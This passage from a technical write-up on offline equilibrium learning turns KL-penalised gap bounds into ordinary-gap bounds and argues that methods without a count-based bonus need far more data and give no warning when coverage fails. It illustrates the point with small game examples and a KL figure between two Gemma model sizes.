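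None of the four papers converts its bound into one on the ordinary gap. The conversion that follows is a calculation from their bounds, not a published result. With a uniform reference over A actions per player, the KL divergence of any strategy is at most log A. Ignoring the penalty can therefore raise each player's best deviation by at most log A/η, which gives

ordinary gap ≤ penalised gap + 2 log A/η

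The last term is small only when η is large, but the bound on the penalised gap grows like η³/n. The two terms shrink at the same rate if η grows like n^(1/4), and their sum then shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Halving the error takes 16 times as many records, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

With ten actions per player and the other numbers as in the table, reaching an ordinary gap of 0.1 requires η ≈ 61 and about 800 billion records. A shorter argument, which uses only the stability step and the fact that the ordinary gap changes by at most ‖μ̂ − μ*‖ + ‖ν̂ − ν*‖, lowers the requirement to about 60 billion records, but the rate is still n^(−1/4). The pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues does not depend on η, so the learner can make the penalty negligible and needs only about 1.3 million records if the coverage coefficient stays at 10. A better proof might improve the conversion,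 but the published 1/n rates do not show that dropping the bonus makes ordinary equilibria easier to learn.

### Coverage without a bonus

The coverage condition is also stricter than its name suggests, because a player at the penalised equilibrium uses every action that the reference uses, if only rarely. Unilateral deviations therefore reach every combination of these actions. If the class G contains every possible payoff table, the data must include all of those cells. In the two-by-two Game 1, PNVI found the exact equilibrium (a1, b1) without any records of (a2, b2), but with a uniform reference, the same missing cell makes C_uni infinite. Shared features can relax this requirement by letting the learner estimate a missing cell from the others.

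Coverage is a serious problem for language models. Ye and colleagues compared the answers of two sizes of Google's Gemma model and found an average KL divergence of 456, so the two models' probabilities for the same answer typically differ by a factor of about e^456. They concluded that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and then studied methods that collect new comparisons during training.

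Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as implicit pessimism, because the learner hardly uses actions that the reference rarely plays, however good they look. This protects the learner only if the reference also rarely plays actions with little data. Suppose a learner has 499 records of an option that always pays 0.5 and one record of a worse option, which happened to pay 1. With η = 2, the penalised rule chooses the worse option 0.5% of the time if the reference copies the proportions in the data, and 73% of the time if the reference is uniform. A count-based bonus accounts for the worse option having only one record, whatever the reference is.

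The methods without a bonus also give no indication when coverage fails. In the two-by-two games with no records of (a2, b1), least squares may assign any payoff to that cell. If it assigns 0 when the true payoff is 1, the algorithm with a weak penalty returns a pair of strategies close to (a1, b1), whose ordinary gap is 0.75. PNVI's gap and certificate on the same data are both 0.5.
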